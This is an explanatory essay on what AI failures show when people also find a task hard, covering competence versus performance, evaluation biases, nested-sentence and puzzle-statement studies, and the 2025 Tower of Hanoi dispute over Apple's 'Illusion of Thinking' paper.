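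This estimate comes from a regression, so it is not directly comparable to the correlations above. It also rests on only ten exam questions, which is why the interval is wide. More importantly, disagreement among raters is a different kind of difficulty from failure. Two people may disagree about a grade because the grading instructions are vague, even though both find the job easy. Hardy argues that models fail for other reasons, such as children's unconventional spelling or small changes in the wording of the instructions. He also found that models matched human grades less well on reading questions than on science questions.

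### Why the figures differ

Agreement depends partly on which people are tested. Medical students' results separate questions that need a little knowledge from those that need a lot. Adults without medical training would mostly guess among the five options, so their success rates would cluster near 20%, the ranking of questions by difficulty would be mostly chance, and its correlation with any model's results would probably fall. Spelling Bee players enjoy word games, so they might easily find words that other people would miss.

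Averaging has an even larger effect. Zhou and colleagues sorted the questions in each family into 30 groups by human difficulty and correlated the groups' average results, which removes most of the variation between individual questions. Suppose a model's success rate falls evenly from 90% on the easiest questions to 30% on the hardest. With large enough groups, the rank correlation between human difficulty and the model's average results will be 1. Correlating human difficulty with whether the same model answered each question correctly gives only about 0.35. The high correlations of 2024 and the values near 0.3 in later work could therefore reflect much the same relationship.

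Ceiling effects lower the figures too, because a model that answers nearly everything correctly leaves little to rank. Suppose that a model fails a share p of the questions, and that these are exactly the ones people find hardest. Even with this perfect agreement, the rank correlation between human difficulty and the model's right or wrong answers reaches only

√(3 × p × (1 − p))

This maximum is 0.87 for a model that fails half the questions and 0.52 for one that fails 10%. GPT-5.4 failed 0.5% of the text questions in the second-year German exam, so the correlation between its failures and student difficulty could not exceed about 0.12. Cirkel and colleagues avoided such a low maximum by averaging over several models, some of them much weaker. The correlation of 0.318 therefore depends heavily on which questions the weaker models fail, and it may not describe the best models.

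Models also appear to resemble each other more than they resemble people. Tuck and Verma found an average correlation of 0.457 between models, compared with at most 0.42 between any model and the human players. They warn that the comparison is rough because they compared models with each other on whole puzzles but with people on single words, and whole-puzzle averages are less noisy. If the resemblance is real, testing more models will not bring the results much closer to the human order of difficulty, because averaging cancels the accidental errors of individual models but not any weaknesses they share.

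The mix of tasks also matters. Wang and colleagues found agreement within each family of puzzles, but pooling the families reversed it. The German correlations cover only text questions, because some of the models could not process images, and therefore leave out the questions on which models lost the most accuracy. All these figures measure human difficulty by failure, expected failure or disagreement, so they do not show whether the time people need for a task predicts AI success better.

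### A shared ranking without a shared cause

People and AI may fail the same hard questions for different reasons. In the Dutch puzzles, both did better when the answer was a common word (success correlated with word frequency at 0.34 for people and 0.45 for models), so familiarity with the word may well help both. But their errors differed. Van Noord and Voors initially marked 79 answers wrong for the best person who attempted all 200 puzzles, and 47 of those were blank. For GPT-5.6 Sol, only 7 of 28 were blank, and most of the others were words that fitted one or two of the clues. The person left a blank when no answer seemed good enough, while the model did so when it reached its limit on output length.

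Sometimes a task looks hard for both people and models because of the test, not their ability. El Assadi and colleagues found that their annotators often disagreed about which emotion a message expressed, and that they matched the official labels only 45.8% of the time. One message, "I am feeling very indecisive and spontaneous", is hard to label with a single emotion. Questionable labels for such messages can lower the scores of both people and models.

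The picture questions in the German exams may be hard for students and AI for different reasons. In the second-year exam, students scored 71.2% on text questions and 64.3% on questions with pictures, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.3% and 82.5%. Students may be unable to name a tissue they can see clearly, whereas the model may misread images of tissue it could identify from a description. Cirkel and colleagues did not investigate these causes. One could separate them by adding an accurate written description of what is visible in each picture, without naming the structure. The description should help a model that misreads images much more than a student who has never learned the anatomy.

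## What an AI's failure shows when people also find the task hard

When people conclude from a failed task that an AI system lacks some human ability, they usually leave part of the argument unstated. In full it runs:

1. The system failed task T.
2. Success at T requires ability A.
3. People have A.
4. So the system lacks an ability that people have.

A language model may fail to multiply two ten-digit numbers without notes. Nearly everyone would fail too, so the task doesn't support the claim that people understand multiplication. Support for that claim has to come from elsewhere, such as people's ability to explain the method and carry it out on paper.

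If people understand multiplication and still get multiplication problems wrong, understanding is not enough for success, so a model's failure on the same problems doesn't show that it lacks understanding. A driving test requires eyesight, but most people who fail it can see well. Inferring from a failure that an ability is missing requires assuming that nothing other than the lack of that ability caused the failure.

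When people also fail a task, they may lack the ability it tests, in which case the AI system isn't missing an ability that people have. Otherwise, they have the ability but fail because of an auxiliary factor, which is something outside the tested ability that lowers a score, such as a confusing answer format or a limit on output length. An auxiliary factor may also have caused the system's failure.

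The argument is stronger when nearly everyone passes T, because their success is evidence that people have A. Even then, the model may face an obstacle that people don't, such as having to count the letters in a word it receives as a single token.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish between a system's competence, which is what it is able to do, and its performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965, and one of its uses was to explain human failures. For example, English speakers know how relative clauses work, but many get lost in "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught squeaked". In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Firestone (2020) attributes such failures to limited memory and attention, and argues that machines' failures should be considered in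 the same way.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026) define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under fair testing conditions. Their definition avoids the word "knowledge", so it doesn't face the possible objection that a machine has no knowledge for its performance to fall short of. Fair conditions also rule out success by luck, for instance when the right answers happen to be very common words.

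Firestone takes his idea of a fair test from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated than at objects resting on a surface. Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines similarly "species-fair", all drawn from research on image recognition.

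Testers can give the machine human limits. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. But the network reads exact pixel values, while a person looks at a screen that may not even display the change, through an eye that blurs it further. These mistakes therefore don't prove that machines process images quite differently from people, although some researchers took them as proof. Elsayed and colleagues designed changes to fool networks whose input first passed through a simulated retina. The altered cats had doglike features, and people who saw them briefly also took them for dogs.

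Testers can also put people under the same limits as the machine. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", an error that seems less absurd given that they must pick a label from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance.

A fair test sometimes requires different materials for people and AI. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but they suddenly fail when the piece is smaller than a critical size. Neural networks' performance declined gradually on the same pieces, but researchers had selected those pieces for people. When Funke and colleagues used pieces selected for the networks, the networks' performance also dropped suddenly.

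A gap that remains after these adjustments is stronger evidence of a difference in underlying ability. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. For machines, Firestone gives the example of judging whether two shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks on this task, and all stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Poor human eyesight could not explain this gap, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Firestone's conclusion covers only that design of network, so it provides little evidence about the systems of 2026.

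### Ways of misjudging a machine

Millière and Rathkopf observe that psychologists are wary of inferring competence from a person's good result, or a lack of competence from a bad one. They argue that researchers who study language models are wary only when the result is good, and they describe two biases that follow from this.

Auxiliary oversight is overlooking the possibility that a failure was caused by an auxiliary factor, one unrelated to the ability being tested. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". The tester can ask the model which sentence is better English, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities often gives better results. Answering the question adds an auxiliary demand because the model must make a judgement about grammar as well as be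 sensitive to it.

A model may also fail because the tester allows it too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf ran an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured the wrong answer, "jars", and after more it favoured the right one, "glow sticks". The model and the question had not changed, so the early error was poor evidence that the model could not solve the problem.

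The other bias they describe, mechanistic chauvinism, concerns success. It is the assumption that a machine isn't really competent if it solves a problem by a method unlike ours. A network that learns a general way to add numbers can add, even if no person adds that way. But the method matters when it limits what the system can do. In an earlier version of their article, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the example of a giant table of memorised sums, which is useless for any sum not in the table.

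The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for the mistake of defining psychological terms around humans while also exaggerating how well humans perform. Firestone remarks that someone who laughs at a machine's error may be imagining a skilled person on a good day, while the machine works in unfavourable conditions. In the argument about task T, this person assumes that people have A, and perhaps that they would also pass T.

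The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, as happened with chess. Like mechanistic chauvinism, it discounts success, but it devalues the task itself, whatever method the machine used. It does not explain why anyone would read too much into a failure.

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing answered a broader argument from failure. Under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities", he discussed claims that no machine will ever do X, where X might be having a sense of humour, falling in love or enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought people mostly reached such claims by generalising from the machines they had seen, which were built for narrow purposes. He attributed many of those machines' limitations to very small storage capacity. His reply is a reason not to infer the limits of all machines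 from those of existing ones, but it doesn't show that any particular machine can do X. Elsewhere in the paper, he considered a proof that machines of a certain kind must get some questions wrong, and replied that people give wrong answers too often to take much pride in machines' errors.

### Nested sentences

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", although "cabinets" is closer and "keys" came first. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) compared an Italian language model with 61 Italian psychology students on sentences like this. The model was a recurrent network, an older type that reads word by word and carries information forward in a fixed set of units. Because very few of its 1,300 units tracked whether a distant subject was singular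 or plural, the researchers predicted that it could keep track of the outer subject ("keys") but would lose track of the inner one ("man").

It did, with an exceptionally high error rate on the inner verb. The students also found the inner verb harder than the outer one but stayed above chance. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, then tested four sizes of GPT-2, a transformer, in English. Without "near the cabinets", the models were close to perfect on the inner verb. With such a phrase, they preferred the wrong verb form more than half the time, which is below chance, when the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. The researchers concluded that transformers have a shortcoming in recursive processing, the handling of phrases nested inside phrases of the same kind.

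The GPT-2 paper tested no people, so the words "unlike humans" in its title rest on the Italian experiment. The students in that experiment saw 540 sentences over two sessions, with instructions beforehand and feedback after each answer. GPT-2 received only the beginning of each sentence, with no indication that this was a grammar test. Researchers also scored the two differently. They counted a model as correct if it gave the right verb form the higher probability, but counted an error for a person who failed to notice a wrong verb.

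Andrew Lampinen tried to make the preparation given to models and people more equal. Lappin (2026) reports in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that Lampinen tested two versions of the language model Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and put either two or eight example sentences before each question. With two examples, which contain less information than the students' instructions, the smaller model did at least as well as people and beat them on the more complex sentences. The larger model beat them on almost all the structures. Eight examples improved both models significantly. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models also handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested in people.

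Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reports that Lampinen found the students seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures, even after training. The original comparison had therefore tested people who had practised against models that had not.

Lampinen changed both the model and the preparation, so Chinchilla may have succeeded simply because it was better than GPT-2. Size alone is unlikely to be the reason, since GPT-3, which has more than twice as many parameters as the larger Chinchilla, also failed to beat chance on the hard condition without examples. A more serious worry is that the examples taught the models a shortcut instead of showing them what to do. Two sentences are too few to teach English agreement, but they might suggest a rule such as "match the second noun". The models'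 success at deeper nesting counts against such a simple rule, and the students had far more opportunity to learn one.

Anyone who used GPT-2 to finish such sentences would have got wrong verbs, but these failures were not evidence that transformers lack an ability people have.

### Short puzzle statements

In 2024, Dentella, Günther and colleagues published *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*. They gave people and language models very short texts, each followed by a question. One text says that Cleo kissed Alice and that Mary kissed both of them. The question is whether anyone kissed Mary, and the intended answer is no. People scored about 90% and the models did worse. The researchers took this as evidence that the models understand language less well than people do.

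Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*, gave the same texts to 120 new participants. Half saw the text and question together, and they scored 85.2%. The other half saw the question only after the text was gone, and they scored 73.0%. Two models from the original experiment, Falcon 180B and GPT-4, scored higher than this second group, and two newer reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, made no errors.

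The people who could reread still fell short of the original 90%. Rakshit and colleagues point out that the earlier figure included very easy control questions, such as whether a door is red after stating that it is. These made up 5% of the questions. Even if everyone had answered them correctly, leaving them out would lower the 90% score only to about 89.5%, so most of the difference must have another cause.

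Preventing rereading may not make the comparison fairer, since it limits people but not the models, which had the whole text available while they answered. Rakshit and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that people normally hear or read language once and reread only when they have failed to understand. That supports treating 73.0% as a measure of ordinary comprehension. But 85.2% is the better figure for a comparison under equal conditions, and at that level people still outscored every model in the original experiment, though the advantage disappeared with the newer models.

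Other results weaken the original conclusion more. In 40% of the puzzles, the question was about an act that people usually return, such as a kiss, a hug or a greeting. People made more errors on these puzzles in all three sets of human data, and so did the two weakest models, Bard and Gemini. A reader who assumes that someone kissed Mary back has understood the text and added a reasonable guess, but the answer is marked wrong.

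The scoring of longer answers was also questionable. One text says that Molly saw Mary hug John and that Mary hugged Molly. A model replied that this did not settle whether Molly hugged John, and the original researchers marked the reply wrong because the intended answer was no. Rakshit and colleagues had new participants judge all 840 of the models' longer answers. Reversing the original mark wherever at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it changed 191 answers from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, a net gain of 137 answers, or about 16 percentage points.

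Llama 2 70B had done worse than people in its written answers, but it assigned the intended answer a higher probability than the alternative on every puzzle. Leivada, Dentella and colleagues object to using such measurements in tests of grammar because researchers cannot take them from people. Millière agrees that people offer no equivalent but replies that the probabilities still show which distinctions a model is sensitive to. The probabilities are relevant to a model's competence, but a user sees only the written answer, and Llama's was often wrong.

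The 2024 paper also mentioned that earlier GPT models had misjudged the grammar of a few difficult sentences. It gave no human judgements, so Rakshit and colleagues asked their 120 participants to rate seven sentences of the same types. On six, the average rating disagreed with the supposedly correct answer. Seven sentences are too few for general claims about grammar, but on these sentences the models had been measured against a standard that most people do not meet, much as Buckner described.

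### When "people fail too" is a poor excuse

Replying that people fail too can be as careless as the inference it answers. Almost every task has some people who fail it, so the reply is nearly always true and means little without the rate at which people fail. On the puzzle statements, people's 15% error rate could not excuse a model that got half the answers wrong.

A high human failure rate is not always an excuse either. How much a failure reveals depends on how likely it would be if the system had the ability:

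odds that A is missing, after the failure = odds before × P(failure if A is missing) / P(failure if A is present)

Suppose that before the test we think a system is equally likely to have A or lack it, and that a system without A would fail 95% of the time. If a system with A would fail 5% of the time, one failure raises the probability that the system lacks A from 50% to 95%. If a system with A would fail 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 61%.

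The human failure rate can be used as the chance of failure with A present only if the obstacle that stops people would also hinder the machine. Limited working memory explains why a person might get a ten-digit multiplication wrong, but a pocket calculator with enough digits doesn't have that limit. If it gives a wrong product, something is broken, however many people would have failed. The same explanation applies partly to a language model that must answer at once, and much less to one that can write out its steps.

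A wrong answer is just as unhelpful to the person who needs it when people also find the task hard. A pharmacist who asks a program to check 500 prescriptions wants to know how many errors it will miss, and would probably choose a program because people get tired and miss some. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, argues that machines should exceed people on tasks of this kind. A low score can therefore be a good reason not to use a system, even when it isn't evidence that the system lacks an ability people have.

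Blaming a failure on auxiliary factors can also become an excuse. One dispute concerned analogy puzzles of the form "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that language models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as a sign that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a program to help them.

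Millière and Rathkopf think the reply could explain the gap. They call a demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. Experiments can show that a demand lowers performance, but whether it is independent of the ability is a matter of judgement. For example, following a newly learned order is arguably a large part of what a shuffled alphabet tests. If defenders reclassified every step that a model gets wrong as auxiliary, no result could count against its ability to reason by analogy.

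A similar problem arises when the obstacle lies inside the model. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, can develop a general method while memorised answers still interfere with it. A critic could say that such a network is not very competent. Millière and Rathkopf answer that researchers can isolate the general method from the interfering process. This is good evidence that the method exists and that more training may remove the interference, as happened in one experiment, although until then the network still gives its users wrong answers.

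Equal scores can also mislead because people and machines may reach them differently. Lappin describes an experiment by Jang and colleagues in which people and models rated how natural sentences sounded. For sentences shown alone, the best model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with people's. When a picture came first, the models' ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, while people's hardly did. Jang and colleagues suggest that people can disregard the picture but that models treat it as part of the context.

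Calling the models incompetent only because their method differs from people's would be mechanistic chauvinism. The difference becomes a defect when it makes the ability fail in new circumstances. Lappin finds such a failure in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models score well on test questions that resemble their training data, but their scores drop quickly on other kinds. He takes this as a sign that the models use powerful pattern recognition instead of deeper reasoning. Equal scores for people and models on the familiar questions would have hidden this difference.

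### Telling a shared limit from a missing ability

If an obstacle caused a failure, the score should recover when testers remove it. People scored about 12 percentage points higher on the puzzle statements when they could reread, and Chinchilla did better on nested sentences when given extra examples. Testers have to try this separately on people and on the AI, because a change that helps one doesn't show why the other failed.

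The help must not do the task itself. A calculator relieves a person's working memory, but it also does the multiplication, so a correct answer doesn't show that the person can multiply. One precaution is to give the same help to someone who is known to lack the ability. If a child who has never learned multiplication improves as much as an adult, the help is doing the task. Pencil and paper, by contrast, should help the adult much more than the child.

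If people and a model share a limit, both should tend to fail on the same items and in the same direction, and both should get worse as testers increase the load on that limit. The puzzles about kissing and hugging meet part of this standard, but they don't prove a shared limit, because a model trained on human writing can reproduce a human mistake without having the limit behind it. An ambiguous question can also mislead both people and models.

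An AI is more likely to lack an ability if it still fails after testers have removed every plausible obstacle and given it ample practice, as happened with the networks that could not learn to compare two shapes. This is never certain, because someone may still devise a more accommodating test that the AI passes. But anyone who then blames another obstacle should name it and say what result would show that it did not cause the failure.

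With machines, researchers can also look for the cause of a failure directly. A model may contain information it doesn't use, so changing the information and watching the answers is a stronger test than only finding it. Gong used this test when he partly erased the competing letters in the N-back memory task.

The Italian study of nested sentences came close to combining these kinds of evidence. The researchers switched off a few units in the recurrent network and found that its accuracy on a single distant subject collapsed. From this they predicted that the network would struggle with two such subjects at once. The network and the students both had most difficulty with the inner verb, as one would expect if both can track only a little at a time. But the network did much worse, and the researchers could not switch off the corresponding part of a student's memory to test whether the cause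 was the same.

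## The Tower of Hanoi dispute of 2025

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), started a public argument about what an AI system's failure at a task shows when many people might fail at it too. The paper reported that leading language models solve small puzzles but fail completely once the puzzles pass a certain size. Most of the argument was about one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi.

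The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move eight discs, the player moves the top seven to the middle peg, moves the largest to the third peg, then moves the seven on top of it. The same method works for any number of discs, but each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take at least 2^n − 1 moves. That is 7 moves for three discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

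### Apple's experiment

Shojaee and colleagues mainly tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These included Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. For comparison, they tested Claude without the thinking mode and DeepSeek-V3, R1's non-reasoning counterpart.

The researchers used three puzzles besides the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, two groups of n checkers in a row have to swap sides, which takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order. The researchers chose these puzzles because they could make each one bigger without changing its rules.

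Each model made about 25 attempts at each size, without tools and with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The researchers discarded answers in the wrong format and used a program to carry out the moves in the rest. An answer failed if any move broke the rules or the final arrangement was wrong, but it did not have to be the shortest solution.

Claude's thinking mode was almost perfect with five discs. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, an essay that welcomed the paper, Marcus read from its charts that Claude scored just under 80% with seven discs and was almost never right with eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved the puzzle 18.2% of the time with eight discs and collapsed with nine. The models without extended reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles but collapsed with fewer discs.

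Two other findings seemed to point to something worse than carelessness. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model collapsed, it began to write less working, although it had plenty of tokens left. The models also collapsed at about the same size when the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, though Goedecke, a blogger who doubts that the puzzle is a useful test of reasoning, notes that some managed one more disc. The researchers concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

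### How small errors add up

The earlier arithmetic for long tasks applies here too. If slips are independent and go uncorrected, a model that gets each move right with probability p has this chance of solving a tower of n discs:

P(success) = p^(2^n − 1)

| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% accuracy per move | Success at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
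| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

If a model makes mistakes at the same rate on every move, each extra disc roughly squares its chance of success, because it doubles the number of moves. A 50% chance becomes 25%, then about 6%, then less than half a percent. This looks like a sudden collapse on a chart of score against number of discs, so such a chart is not enough to show that the model's ability to reason has collapsed.

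Apple's figures for DeepSeek-R1 fit this model well. R1's 18.2% success rate with eight discs implies 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, it should solve nine discs about 3% of the time, which gives it a more than 40% chance of failing all 25 attempts. R1's collapse at nine discs could therefore come from a steady error rate of less than 1% per move.

Claude's results do not fit a constant error rate per move. It solved seven discs nearly 80% of the time, so at a constant rate it would have solved eight over 60% of the time, but it almost never did. With eight discs, its first wrong move typically came around move 50, which corresponds to an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, it would have solved seven discs only about 8% of the time. Its actual score with seven implies an error rate of around 0.2%, so its error rate per move seems to have risen about tenfold when one disc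 was added.

The results for the larger towers also don't fit a steady error rate. At a steady rate, the first mistake should come at about the same point however many moves remain, but Claude's came around move 100 with ten discs and before move 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues are right that this is odd for a system carrying out one procedure.

They also argue that random slips cannot be the main cause, because R1 collapsed even when they set its "temperature" to zero, which makes a model always choose the token it rates most probable. This removes the randomness, but the most probable token can still be wrong. There is also only one standard eight-disc puzzle, so repeated attempts at temperature zero should all give much the same answer and amount to little more than one attempt. R1 failed about four times in five with eight discs at the normal setting, so one more failure is hardly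 surprising.

Claude's sudden loss of accuracy may be due to a change of method. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan (2025), in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, repeated the experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With nine or more discs, the model wrote that doing the task by hand would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced an incorrect list of moves without working them out. This would explain the shorter working and the early mistakes on the tallest towers. But Chan gives no counts, and he saw this starting at nine discs, while accuracy collapsed at eight.

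### Whether people can do it

Critics of the paper objected that people fail at eight discs too. Marcus concedes that "many (not all) humans" get versions of the eight-disc puzzle wrong. Chan says he almost certainly could not write out the 1,023 moves for ten discs without an error, and that by the paper's logic he would lack generalizable reasoning.

Neither of them cites a measurement, and Shojaee and colleagues did not give their puzzles to people. How hard people would find the eight-disc task under the conditions the models faced is therefore unknown. Both sides made the comparison anyway. *The Guardian* ran an adaptation of Marcus's essay with a headline about AI breaking down over "puzzles a child can do". In the original essay, he says that a bright and patient seven-year-old can solve the Tower of Hanoi with practice.

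A reader of Chan's post pointed out that a child with a wooden toy is doing a different task from the models. The child can see where every disc is and can put a disc back after a mistake. The models had to write a list of moves in a fixed format, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. A fair human test would ask adults for the same list, with pencil and paper for working. If they made one unnoticed slip every 200 moves on average, about 28% of them would succeed with eight discs. At five seconds a move, the list would take them over 20 minutes. These figures are guesses at what such a test might find.

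Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead authors, told Marcus that the models did no better when they were given the algorithm and only had to follow it, and that the working they wrote was not logical. He said the argument was based on these observations and did not depend on people having no limits.

This is a stronger argument than the failure alone, but the lack of a human measurement weakens it too, because people who know the algorithm can also lose their place in 255 moves. Chan's simple explanation for why the algorithm did not help is that the models already knew it and had trouble only carrying it out. If so, the result shows a problem with execution and is little evidence of whether the models understand the solution.

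Shojaee and colleagues reply that Checker Jumping is less familiar, and that supplying an algorithm did not help there either. But that algorithm is a trial-and-error search, in which the model tries every possible move and goes back when it gets stuck, so the model still has to do most of the work of finding a solution. *LEAD* (2026), a later study of the same two puzzles, is more informative because it gives models the optimal strategy for both and requires them to write down the position after every move. Testers can then tell whether a model chose the wrong move or lost track of the pieces.

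### Marcus's reply

Marcus thinks that human failure at the same task does not excuse a model's failure, even where humans really do fail. People invented computers to do long and tedious calculations reliably. Conventional programs solve the Tower of Hanoi without errors, beginning computer science students write such programs, and Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, had solved the puzzle with AI by 1957, according to Marcus. A language model that fails at eight discs is therefore worse at the puzzle than machines that have existed for decades. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus adds that nobody can tell in advance where a model will fail, because a model that succeeds with six discs seems to have mastered the puzzle but then fails with eight.

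Marcus also argues that although people often fail for lack of memory, a system with gigabytes of memory has no such excuse. He wants artificial general intelligence to combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability.

His argument is convincing on the question of whether to rely on such a system. Someone who needs 255 correct moves, like the pharmacist with 500 prescriptions, should use the best tool available, which here is a short program. It also matters to anyone using a model for a long procedure that its failures are hard to predict, even if it makes errors at a small, steady rate.

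The comparison with conventional programs does not help Marcus on the separate question of whether the system can reason. Those programs solve the puzzle perfectly but cannot reason about anything else, so perfect execution cannot be a sign of general reasoning. Reasoning does not require perfect execution either, since someone who loses their place at move 140 may still understand the method completely, as with multiplication.

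The point about memory bears on reasoning because it challenges the assumption that people and models fail for the same reason. But a model can store information and still use it incorrectly. A list of 200 earlier moves, many nearly identical, might interfere with choosing the next move much as competing letters did in Gong's memory experiment, though Gong did not test this.

Chan replies that human intelligence is general even though people can't write out 1,023 moves flawlessly. People can notice that a program would do the job better, and write one. The two men disagree partly about what to call "general". Marcus is describing the machine he would like built, while Chan is asking whether models could eventually surpass people at what people already do. A model's failure at eight discs is evidence that it isn't the machine Marcus wants, but it is weak evidence on Chan's question.

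### Output limits, impossible puzzles and code

The best-known rebuttal of the paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), raised three more objections. Claude Opus wrote most of the text. The Decoder, a news site, later reported that Lawsen had meant the rebuttal as a joke and that it contained many mistakes. Some of its points are nevertheless correct, so each has to be checked on its merits.

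One objection is that the answers were too long for the models to write. Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per move, which makes roughly 2,550 tokens for eight discs, 41,000 for twelve and 82,000 for thirteen. A model limited to 64,000 tokens could not list the moves for thirteen discs even if it did no working. But the length limit cannot explain a collapse at eight or nine discs, as Lawsen admits in the revised version of the comment. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the results for more than twelve discs, and point out that the first mistakes came long before the models reached any limit.

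Lawsen's revised version suggests instead that the models choose to stop early, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". *Lost in Context* (2026) uses the Tower of Hanoi to study this sort of behaviour, which it calls "context anxiety". Stopping early could explain an unfinished list of moves, but it could not explain an illegal move a fifth of the way through unless the model had already stopped working out the moves.

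Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four discs, and often made legal moves back and forth without making progress. Keeping each answer short therefore does not prevent the failure, nor would it stop slips from adding up, since one mistake in any of the requests still spoils the whole solution.

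The objection about impossible puzzles is stronger. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the original experiment included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure. Some readers of Chan's post wondered whether the researchers had used a larger boat for these cases, because the paper's appendix could be read that way, but the main text gave a capacity of three. Shojaee and colleagues now report only the cases with fewer than six pairs. They reply that their conclusion stands because models mostly failed with just three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve.

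Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on solvable cases. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that it had little difficulty with a boat for two, and that with a boat for four it reliably took 100 pairs across. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three. A boat for four allows an easy routine in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back, so nobody is separated from their agent. This makes the success with 100 pairs less impressive, but the routine still takes 197 crossings. The same model that failed at the 255 moves of eight discs could therefore produce nearly 200 correct moves on this puzzle. This suggests that the number of moves is a poor measure of AI difficulty when comparing different puzzles, as Shojaee and colleagues also acknowledge.

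Chan, one of the paper's critics, found that models did much better with three pairs when he called the puzzle by its well-known names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals". He takes this as a sign that they partly remembered a solution. It is probably the best evidence in the dispute that models depend on familiar patterns.

The last objection is that models can solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program. Lawsen asked four models for a function that prints the moves for fifteen discs. Their answers were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Listing all 32,767 moves would have taken over 300,000 tokens.

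Marcus replies that programs for this puzzle are all over the web, and that a model may copy one without understanding it. Like Shojaee and colleagues, he compares this to a mathematics exam in which a teacher testing whether a student can integrate by hand will not accept an answer from software. Chan asks why anyone should judge the model without its tools, when products such as ChatGPT include them.

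Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different tasks. The fifteen-disc puzzle is easy for AI with a code interpreter, but it was impossible for these models without one, much as multiplying very long numbers is for a person without paper. The exam analogy supports banning the tool only if the aim is to test execution by hand. A test of understanding could change the puzzle so that the familiar program no longer works, for example by starting with the discs scattered over all three pegs, and ask for a new program.

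### The same puzzles in 2026

Newer models still show these failures. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two newer ones, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both released in 2025. Across the puzzles, accuracy was high at small sizes but dropped abruptly at larger ones, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. The results do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

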